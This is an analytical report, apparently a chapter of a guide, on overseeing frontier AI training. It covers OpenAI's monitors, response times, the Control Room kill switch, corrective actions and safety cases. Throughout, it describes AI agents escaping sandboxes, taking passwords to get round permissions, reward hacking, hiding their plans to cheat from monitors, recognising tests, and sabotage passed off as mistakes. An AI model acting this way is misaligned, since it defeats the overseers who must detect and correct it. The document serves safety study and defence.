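For these workloads, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. If an action comes just after a check, the response could then take about 75 minutes: 30 until the next check, 15 for the alert to reach someone, and up to 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the work. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days but far too slow to stop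 a database from being deleted or a password from being leaked, so the developer has to prevent those by limiting what the model can access.

When choosing critical checkpoints, a team can count monitoring as a later step that would catch a failure only if both the alert and the response are complete before the harm occurs.

According to Diario TI, false alarms also prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every workload, and only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. This is a significant gap, because internal use gives models access to some of the company's most sensitive systems. After release, monitoring relies even less on OpenAI's staff. The external monitor, which covers some uses of the most capable models, can pause a conversation and alert the customer,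 but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers, partly for privacy reasons.

### How much the replay proves

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents in the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sealed environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stepped in before the agents reached any outside service.

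These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of them. Replaying a known incident is also a favourable test. By August, OpenAI had used lessons from the investigation to improve one of its monitors at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the October system benefited from that work, the replay tested it on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. A replay also can't show whether a tired engineer would have believed the alert. Even if the test were fair, it would be a single trial, and a monitor that catches only 5% of such incidents would have a 1 in 20 chance of passing it.

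A live case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI didn't know about it beforehand. A model reached the internet from a training environment, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a success like this doesn't show how many escapes the monitors missed.

To estimate recall, a developer has to plant harmful sessions and count how many the monitor finds. The arithmetic is the same as for clean test runs, so 60 planted cases without a miss would show that recall on cases of that kind is at least 95%. Showing the 99% recall that the invented developer may need for break-outs would take about 300 cases without a miss. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Its October account gives no detection rates, but reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly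 more than those built on two other models in the same family, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several flaws, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

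Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems with a similar structure but a different purpose. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest on the forum LessWrong, covers a paper from each. In both systems, probes screen traffic first and a language model examines what they flag. Anthropic's probes are meant to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. They use activations from all of the model's layers and judge the question and answer together. Google DeepMind's probes use a single middle layer and judge only the user's input, to catch cyberattacks.

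Both systems monitor for misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model. A monitor that reads only the input would be little use against the hypothetical developer's hazard, because an ordinary request can lead to an unauthorised action. According to the digest, neither paper addresses the possibility that RL could teach a model to evade the probes.

### Monitorability

Even a good monitor depends on the model leaving readable evidence. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it is going to cheat before doing so is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

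A basic measurement of the monitor requires sessions in which the evaluators already know what happened. The hypothetical developer could collect 200 sessions in which the model cheated on a task and 200 in which it didn't, using evidence the monitor can't see, such as the scorer's logs, to tell them apart.

1. Give the monitor the reasoning and the actions. It flags 180 of the cheating sessions (90%) and wrongly flags 10 of the honest ones (5%).
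2. Give it only the actions, and adjust it so that it still wrongly flags 10. It now flags 120 of the cheating sessions (60%). The written reasoning is therefore worth 30 percentage points.
3. Repeat both steps with the next model, using the same monitor and similar tasks. If the first figure falls from 90% to 70%, the new model is less monitorable.

The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, so the developer should keep the monitor fixed when comparing models. It can then test separately whether a stronger monitor makes up for the fall in the result.

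OpenAI found a decrease of this kind in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says it takes the decrease very seriously. If later generations show similar decreases, it expects it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current systems. It is studying why its models have gained more control over what they write in their reasoning, and whether it can reverse this in future runs. It is also looking into defences against misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, and into alternatives such as monitoring activations.

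The fall probably matters most in frontier RL runs. These runs skip the probes, so the first layer to examine them is a reviewer that reads the model's reasoning and actions. If OpenAI wants activations to replace some of the evidence it is losing, it will have to rely on its probes for work that currently bypasses them.

A fall in monitorability is also easy to miss in daily use. If recall in the earlier example dropped from 95% to 70%, the first stage would miss 3 harmful sessions in a million instead of 0.5, but alerts would fall only from about 1,010 to 1,007, which is too small a change to notice on a dashboard. The invented developer should therefore repeat the test with planted sessions at intervals during the run, and set a limit on recall just as it does for unauthorised actions.

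### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training can make a model harder to monitor. Suppose the grader in an RL run has access to the model's reasoning and lowers the score when it detects a plan to cheat. The model could then improve its score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. The grader rewards both equally if it can't detect the cheating any other way.

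OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent. The company therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure to frontier models' reasoning. Its September 2026 guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see the reasoning.

OpenAI applies the same principle to its monitors. When a monitor flags a training session, the company leaves the score unchanged and keeps the session in the training data, so the model gains nothing by hiding its intent from the monitor. But an attempt that succeeded by cheating also keeps its high score, which may teach the model to cheat again. Developers can reduce this problem by closing the loophole in the task or having the grader penalise cheating that shows up in the actions and results. The Indian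 Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning up the training tasks and adjusting graders to penalise such attempts.

Even then, some pressure on the reasoning may remain. If engineers keep changing a run until the monitor stops raising flags, they may end up with a model that behaves well or one whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect. A second monitor that nobody uses to adjust the training would help distinguish these two outcomes.

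A written rule isn't enough to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of the RL training for its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a Redwood Research researcher examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A developer can prevent this accident by removing the reasoning from each transcript before it reaches the grader, and by checking a sample of what the grader actually receives.

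## Specifying what must happen when a limit is missed

When a test or monitor shows that a model has missed a limit, a release may be a few days away or an expensive training run may be in progress, which makes it a bad time to start working out how to respond. US rules require operators of meat plants and nuclear reactors to settle their response beforehand, and AI developers can borrow a good deal from those rules.

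### Two older rules

The rule for meat plants is 9 CFR 417.3, and eCFR's *Corrective actions* has the full text (eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations). A plant's HACCP plan has to describe the corrective action for a missed limit and make someone responsible for taking it. The action must ensure that:

- staff identify the cause and remove it
- the critical control point is under control again
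- the plant has measures to prevent a recurrence
- no harmful product goes on sale as a result.

Suppose a fan in the patty plant's oven breaks and a temperature reading is too low. Staff repair the fan, check that the next patties are hot enough, and add the fan to the maintenance schedule. They also have to deal with every patty cooked since the last good reading, because nobody knows exactly when the fan broke. If a problem arises that the plan doesn't cover, the plant must hold the affected product and review whether it is fit to sell. A trained person then decides whether to add the problem to the plan.

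eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the nuclear rule at 10 CFR 50.36, sets more than one kind of limit. A *safety limit* protects the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and review the cause, and may not restart until the NRC authorises it. A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant can run safely. If performance falls below that level, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedial action that the plant's specifications permit.

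The NRC's standard specifications also set a deadline. They require all the backup components of a safety system to work, and when one doesn't, the operator has a specified time to put the plant in a safe condition. For example, a plant with two emergency pumps might have three days (an invented figure) to repair a broken one. If the repair isn't finished by then, the plant has to shut down.

The food rule is more useful on what to do with affected product, and the nuclear rule on deadlines and restarting. Between them they suggest that a complete response has six parts:

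1. A trigger, precise enough that staff don't have to debate whether it has happened. The developer should decide, for instance, whether an attempt that the sealed environment blocked counts as a failure. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that it should.
2. An action that staff can take immediately.
3. An owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
4. A deadline, and a default if nobody meets it.
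5. A treatment for whatever the failure has already affected, going back to the last good result.
6. A restart condition that someone outside the team could check.

Stopping everything isn't always the safest action. The NRC once examined whether it was safer to shut down a reactor or keep it running while part of its emergency cooling was out of order. The answer depended heavily on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the reactor's water supply, since the plant would then need the failed equipment. An AI agent that loses access halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave two incomplete copies. A hold on all work with a model would also stop the experiments that might explain the failure. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure environments after the July breach, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security. The plan should therefore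 list what keeps running during a hold, including the monitor and the logs.

### What each corrective action fixes

| Action | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Prevents further harm from the run, use or release | Idle chips and a later release | The cause |
| Return to an earlier saved snapshot | Removes what the model has learned since | The training done since | The tasks and scorers that taught it |
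| Retraining | Can change the tendency itself | More computing power and a new round of tests | Possibly a less visible form of the behaviour |
| Narrower access | Limits what a bad action can reach | A less useful model | The tendency |
| Stronger isolation | Keeps bad actions inside the training environment | Engineering time and slower research | The tendency, once the model leaves that environment |
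| Withdrawal after release | Stops further use through the developer's servers | Disruption for customers, and lost revenue | Harm already done |

A hold mainly gives a developer time to take the other actions. After the July breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one, let some resume under new controls, and required further changes to others. The company said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Clearing workloads one by one lets harmless work restart early, but it also gives every team a reason to argue that its work is harmless.

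If the invented developer saves a snapshot every 100,000 tasks in its run of 2 million (all its figures in this section are invented), going back one snapshot means repeating 5% of the run. But it has to go back to before the behaviour began, which may be several snapshots before the test that found it. It also has to fix the scorer or task that taught the behaviour, or the model will probably learn it again. According to a news report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI hopes to go back much further with GPT‑6.1 Astra, the model it decided not to release, by putting the same base model through new RL runs.

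Retraining is the only action in the table that aims to change what the model tends to do, and there is some evidence that it can work broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI supplemented a normal RL run with a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking and other problems. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. But a model can improve on a benchmark and still be well above a limit of 1 failure per 1,000 tasks.

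Isolation works best during training and doesn't help much with a model that customers want to connect to their own systems. When training frontier models, OpenAI now restricts what a model can do inside its sandbox, runs the work in virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early list of options for models already on the market. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour, which makes it practical to build agents that work unattended. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise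 a small country's government. The company already has a plan for this kind of misuse, so it restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and informs the authorities. It spends several months tracking down the culprits and adding safeguards, then lifts the limit again.

O'Brien and colleagues advised companies to reserve the right to impose such restrictions in their contracts, and to agree on fallback systems with customers who depend on the model. They also warned that companies would be reluctant to use these powers, because withdrawing a model can damage their reputation, cost money and help a less careful rival. Their approach doesn't work for published weights, and it starts only after release. The July breach happened during an internal evaluation, so developers now need similar plans much earlier.

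### Automatic pauses, output tracing and a 35-second stop

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier RL training require an affected run to pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. This is the right default because a missed alert then causes a delay instead of an accident. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety argument for them.

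Pausing a run only when an alert goes unanswered would not have helped in a case from earlier that month, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A model had reached an outside chatbot from its training environment, but the run "did not stop automatically as expected", as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI. This led to confusion about whether it should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for possible false alarms doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide to pause the activity. The invented developer could make the pause automatic after 30 minutes unless a named person has recorded why the alert is false.

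How much this stricter rule delays the run depends on the monitor. The two-stage monitor in the earlier example sends people about 29 alerts per million sessions, or 57 over the full run if each task is one session. If each alert paused the whole run for half an hour, the run would lose about 29 hours, which is tolerable in a run that lasts weeks. The first stage alone would send about 2,000 alerts and pause the run for a total of about six weeks, so somebody would soon switch the rule off.

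The guidelines also cover what a misaligned model has already influenced. Developers often use one model to write training data for another or to grade its attempts. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI wants training systems to make all such uses of a misaligned model easy to identify, so that staff can remove the effects if necessary. The patty plant likewise traces everything cooked since the last good reading.

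Suppose the invented developer learns that one snapshot rewards other models for getting round permissions. The snapshot has written 20,000 training examples and graded 300,000 attempts by a smaller model. The developer could trace the effects like this:

1. Find every example and grade that came from the snapshot. This is possible only if the developer labelled each one with its source when it was made.
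2. Set aside the examples that no model has trained on yet.
3. List the models that have already trained on the examples or grades, and when they started.
4. Return those models to a snapshot from before that date, or test them for the same fault.
5. Repeat the search for anything those models have produced in turn.

The fourth step is usually the most expensive. Engineers can delete 20,000 examples from a folder in seconds, but they have no reliable way to remove what a model has already learned from them. They also need to search the company's own tools for code the snapshot wrote, since those tools may include the tests that the next model has to pass.

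In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system for stopping research models quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as an RL run or an evaluation, the job requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
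3. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. Control Room then refuses permission, so the job gets no more output.

The delay arises because the engine relies on a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. It put the check in the inference engine because researchers' code varies from team to team and changes often, so a stop built into that code could easily break. If Control Room fails, the engine denies all requests.

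The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the clock starts when Control Room receives the instruction, after someone or something has noticed the problem and decided to act. Under the targets Help Net Security reported in August, those earlier steps could take up to an hour after a concern surfaces, so the stop itself adds only about 1% to that time. CIOL adds that the rest of the job may keep running without the model. A program the model had already started could presumably keep copying files, so a developer would also need a way to freeze the job's computers and cut their network connections. OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room or said how often it has used the system.

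### Two unauthorised actions before a release

The invented developer now reaches the checkpoint before external release, and its model takes 2 unauthorised actions in 3,000 test tasks. The model fails, because its true rate could plausibly be about twice the limit. Staff have already used the same model internally for 50,000 tasks. The developer agreed on this response months ago:

| Action | Owner | Deadline | Finished when |
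|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the external release | Release manager | Immediately | The model meets the restart condition |
| Cut the model off from stored passwords in internal use | Security engineer on call | 1 hour | A trial login by the model fails |
| Search the records of internal use for similar actions | Head of security | 3 days | Someone has reviewed every match and replaced any exposed passwords |
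| Trace the training data and grades the model has produced | Head of data | 3 days | Staff have decided whether to keep, test or discard each batch |
| Find the cause | Head of training | 14 days | An experiment supports the explanation |
| Correct and retest the model | Head of training, with testers from another team | 30 days, or drop this version | The model passes on fresh tasks |

The trigger is any result that fails to show a rate below 1 per 1,000. The restart condition is that staff have finished all the other rows of the table.

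Two failures in a test justify the search of internal records because, at the observed rate, 50,000 internal tasks would include about 33 unauthorised actions, or about 105 at the upper end of the plausible range. The failed release test is therefore also a reason to doubt the earlier decision to allow internal use.

The training team reads the two failed attempts and finds that the permitted way to get a file was broken in both, so the model used a password from a log file instead. The team then tests this explanation with two methods that, according to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines recommend for finding root causes. One is *resampling*, which means running the model many times from the same point. When the team reruns the model from just before it took the password, it takes the password in 40 of 200 runs, and in none once the team repairs the permitted way to get the file. The other is *ablation*,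 which means removing a suspected cause to see whether the behaviour disappears. The team suspects a scorer that gave full marks for any file the model retrieved, however the model got it. When engineers repeat part of the training from an earlier snapshot without that scorer, the model mostly stops taking passwords.

The explanation makes the result look much worse than a narrow miss. Only 10 of the 3,000 test tasks had a broken route, and a 20% chance of failure on each would account for the 2 failures. If 5% of customers' tasks have broken routes, then at that failure rate the model would take an unauthorised action in 1% of all tasks. That is 10 per 1,000, ten times the limit.

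According to Newslow and Schmidt's *Hazard Analysis Critical Control Points (HACCP)*, a missed limit in food safety must also trigger an automatic review of the whole HACCP plan. Here, a review would find that the release test had too few broken routes and that the check before internal use had probably missed the same problem.

### Corrections that only make the test pass

The quickest way to pass the release test would be to train the model on the tasks it failed. The model might learn to respect permissions. It might instead learn only to leave passwords in log files alone, and still use an access key it finds in a settings file, or it might learn to recognise this kind of test. In all three cases, it would pass a retest on the same tasks.

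In OpenAI's experiment with penalising "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour likewise continued after models stopped writing about it. OpenAI took another internal model offline to build new safeguards after it got round restrictions. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. A replay like this is good evidence that safeguards catch known failures, but only weak evidence that they will catch new ones. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, praises the decision to take the model offline but warns that a company which uses failures only to "patch the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb.

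One remedy is to withhold some test tasks from the people making the correction. The hypothetical developer's testers could write new tasks with broken routes that involve access keys and borrowed accounts as well as passwords, and show only half of them to the training team. If the failure rate falls from 20% to 0% on the tasks the team has seen but only to 15% on the others, the training has mostly fixed the failure on the seen tasks and not its underlying cause.

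Knowing the cause also lets the developer retest for it with fewer tasks. If the model completes 300 new broken-route tasks without a failure, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 1%. With broken routes in 5% of real tasks, this cause would then add fewer than 0.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks. The developer still needs the general test of 3,000 tasks, because the model may have other faults.

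A model can also pass simply because the developer keeps testing it. If a test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

| Tries | Chance that a bad model passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The hypothetical developer's release test has this error rate for a model that fails once per 1,000 tasks. Repeated testing can mislead even honest engineers. They may make a small change after each failure, and when the model finally passes, they will naturally credit the last change. Testing all 20 snapshots from a run and releasing whichever one passes creates the same problem.

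Banning retests would be too strict, because even a model with half the permitted failure rate fails this test 78% of the time. The developer can instead decide beforehand how many tries to allow and divide the 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit among them. With two tries, each gets 2.5%, which requires about 3,700 tasks without a failure. With ten, each gets 0.5%, which requires about 5,300. Each try needs fresh tasks, and whoever approves the release should see the results of every try.

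Sometimes nobody will find the required explanation. A team with a deadline may also accept a plausible explanation without testing it, so the response table requires an experiment. If the 14 days pass without an explanation, the developer could drop this version of the model or propose a narrower release in which the model has no access to stored passwords or customers' accounts. The narrower release would be a different use of the model, so it would need a new decision and its own tests.

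## Making the safety case that a checkpoint decides on

When the invented developer reaches a critical checkpoint, it has test results, monitoring records and perhaps a few completed corrections. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence justifies the next step. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion can find the exact point they disagree with.

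The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Two papers from 2024 did much to bring the idea to frontier AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose unacceptable risk. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues described a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and categorized the arguments a developer could use.

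### A case for scaling up the RL run

A safety case starts with a top claim specific enough that it could turn out to be false. The developer breaks this claim into sub-claims that would together establish it, supports each sub-claim with evidence, and states the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to support it.

The hypothetical developer now wants to scale up its RL run to 2 million tasks with real tools. It will accept at most 0.1 expected harmful break-outs over the whole run (all its figures in this section are invented). The top claim of its safety case is that the run will stay within this limit if it uses a particular sealed environment and monitor.

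| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model tries to break out at most once per 100,000 tasks | No attempts in a pilot run of 30,000 tasks | It behaves the same with real tools as with simulated ones |
| At most 5% of attempts succeed | The model failed in all 60 practice break-outs | The full run uses the same network settings as the practice |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of successful break-outs before they do harm | It caught all 30 planted break-outs in time | Real break-outs resemble the planted ones |

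If all three sub-claims are true, the earlier formula gives an expected 0.1 harmful break-outs, which is exactly the limit. Someone who saw only the middle column, where every test result is perfect, would probably approve the run.

The case still fails, because a pilot of 30,000 tasks without an attempt shows only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the rate in the first sub-claim. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harmful break-outs is 1. The developer could run a pilot ten times as long. It would probably be much cheaper to show that the monitor catches 99% of break-outs, which would take about 300 planted break-outs without a miss and bring the expected number back to 0.1. Nobody would have noticed the gap, or known how to close it, from any single test result.

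The assumptions need to be checked as carefully as the arithmetic. If the model can tell that the pilot's tools are simulated, a longer pilot won't show how it behaves with real ones. The developer might have to begin with a short part of the real run under closer supervision and treat the result as new evidence. The model also keeps changing during the run, so the case needs another sub-claim that staff will notice a relevant change in time, supported by tests after every 100,000 tasks and regular checks of the monitor.

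In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a doubt that could undermine part of the argument. One defeater here is that the engineers who built the monitor also wrote the planted break-outs, and may have written only the kinds they knew it could catch. The developer should list such doubts in the case and either answer each one or say that it can't.

### Inability, safeguards and dispositions

Most arguments in these cases have one of three forms. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model's dispositions make it unlikely to try. Clymer and colleagues call these inability, control and trustworthiness.

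The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause the harm in question. If a model can't write working attack code, for example, it hardly matters whether it would attempt an attack. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. But the argument holds only until the model improves, and poor testing can make a capable model look harmless.

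A control argument works for more capable models. The developer assumes that the model may try to cause harm and shows that isolation, monitoring or access rules would stop it. Staff can test this fairly directly by attacking the safeguards or having a strong model attack them. The result depends on how skilled the attackers are, so a safeguard that has held against a weaker model may not hold against a stronger one.

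The third kind of argument becomes more important as models outgrow the other two, and it is the hardest to support. Its evidence comes mostly from behaviour in tests, which the model may recognise as tests. Evidence from several stages of a model's development and use can strengthen it. In a pilot assessment at OpenAI, for example, Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded subversion as well as whether models attempted it in tests or internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Even good dispositions may not be enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have argued that humans could still lose control of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

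Clymer and colleagues also describe a fourth form, deference, in which the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has reason to trust. The developer would first need a safety case for the advisers.

The invented developer's case combines different kinds of argument. Its first sub-claim is about the model's dispositions, its second depends on both the strength of the sealed environment and the model's ability to break out of it, and its third is about a safeguard. This combination gives the case some protection against an error in any one argument. If the model attempted break-outs more often than expected, the other two sub-claims would still reduce the damage, though not enough to meet the limit.

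*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) works through a control argument for an AI assistant. A hypothetical developer has testers try to get around its safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then estimates the remaining risk by modeling how many people that much effort would deter. It keeps testing after release so that it can track the risk and have a chance to respond before a new threat does much harm.

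Suppose 1,000 people a year would seek help with a dangerous project if evading the safeguards took an hour, but only 50 would persist if it took 100 hours. If 1 in 500 of those who persist would succeed, raising the effort from 1 hour to 100 reduces the expected number of successes from 2 a year to 0.1. Then someone publishes a trick that testers find cuts the effort to 10 hours. The developer estimates that 300 people would now persist, which raises the expected number to 0.6 a year. If the limit is 0.2, the developer has to fix the safeguard or restrict access by a date it set beforehand.

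The weak point is the estimate of how many people would give up. Testers can measure how many hours it takes to evade a filter, but there is very little data on how persistent would-be attackers are, so the developer has to rely heavily on expert judgement.

### OpenAI's guidelines for RL training

Most early work on AI safety cases was about release. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to RL training, where the invented developer has its first checkpoint. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI systems develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It doesn't seem to have published a completed one, so outsiders can't easily judge how close it has come to that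 ideal.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. A developer that followed them would still need separate arguments for its later checkpoints.

According to 卜, the technical part of the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. These correspond roughly to the three sub-claims in the invented developer's case.

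For alignment training, OpenAI wants AI agents and people to look for faulty tasks that a model could exploit for a high score. thezvi's outline of the guidelines also lists analysis of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends "specific blocking thresholds" for this.

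Such a threshold makes sense but could backfire. Suppose the invented developer blocks its run if the model mentions being tested in more than 5% of test transcripts. A team at 6% could get below the threshold by training the model not to mention tests, though the model might still recognise them just as often. The developer would have to forbid training against such remarks and use a second measure of recognition that doesn't depend on what the model writes unprompted.

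For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking the sandbox and the systems that host it, using saved snapshots from frontier runs. The attacks need a safety analysis first, which is sensible because a snapshot that can find a flaw might also escape through it. Staff should also attack every service the model could reach during training, such as an internet cache, which stores copies of web pages and could let the model escape if it is flawed. Monitoring should have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, in addition to the automatic pause for unanswered alerts.

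卜 reports that someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

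A dissenting report is a good defence against a team's wish to believe its own argument. In the hypothetical developer's case, a dissenter might repeat the calculation with the pilot's real upper bound and find the tenfold gap. But a dissenter who has long worked alongside the team may share its assumptions, particularly about what a sealed environment can withstand.

OpenAI recommends pausing every affected run when a new discovery may invalidate its safety case. To do this, a developer has to know which assumptions each run depends on. If three runs share a sandbox and one team finds a hole in it, none of the three safety cases can still support the sub-claim that relies on the sandbox, though the other two teams had no part in the discovery.

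The last part covers investigations of misaligned behaviour. During an investigation, OpenAI wants staff to get regular updates and be able to request the original transcripts. The company should publish the findings afterwards, and it should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but that it would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the guidelines' reliance on enumeration, presumably because a developer can list and address every risk it knows about and still miss the one that matters. That is a fair criticism of the technical part. The dissenting report goes some way towards answering it, since it gives one person the job of finding what the list left out.

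### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. This is an inability argument with two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.
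2. In tests on stand-in tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. They came from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of the case's top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on published material. They first read the case independently, then went through it using a method called Assurance 2.0, worked out several ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, and looked for counterexamples.

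They praised Google DeepMind for making its argument so explicit and for releasing its tests. They wrote that the structure of most public justifications for releasing a frontier model is much less clear. The clarity of Google DeepMind's argument made it possible to find specific faults in it.

Google DeepMind had left several terms undefined. The reviewers adopted their own definition of "severe harm", which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps a few researchers has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that changes code in Android or Chrome.

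The case also did not make clear when it would stop being valid. Developers are trying to increase situational awareness because it makes AI products more useful, and they are also trying to increase some of the abilities that underlie stealth. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The reviewers' most important objection was to the first step. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers cited two accidents that required no stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary checks failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software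 deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion definition, but CrowdStrike's is well above it. A model that writes thousands of changes a day would have many chances to get a harmful one through, and could pass off a discovered attempt as an honest mistake. This weakens the objection, which a defender of Google DeepMind might raise, that such accidents are rare among millions of routine updates and that a scheming model would have to cause one on purpose. The accidents cast serious doubt on the claim that sabotage requires exceptional stealth, though they don't show that it would be easy. If sabotage doesn't require exceptional stealth, the safety case fails even if every test in the second step was accurate.

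The reviewers could not determine whether Google DeepMind had used the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. If it was research, many of the gaps are easier to excuse. They also acknowledged that the company may have internal supporting documents. But a case for a critical checkpoint needs to name the decision it supports, because that decision determines how much evidence is needed. Giving a few researchers access to a model might require a very different case from giving everyone at Google access.

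### Criticism from safety engineers

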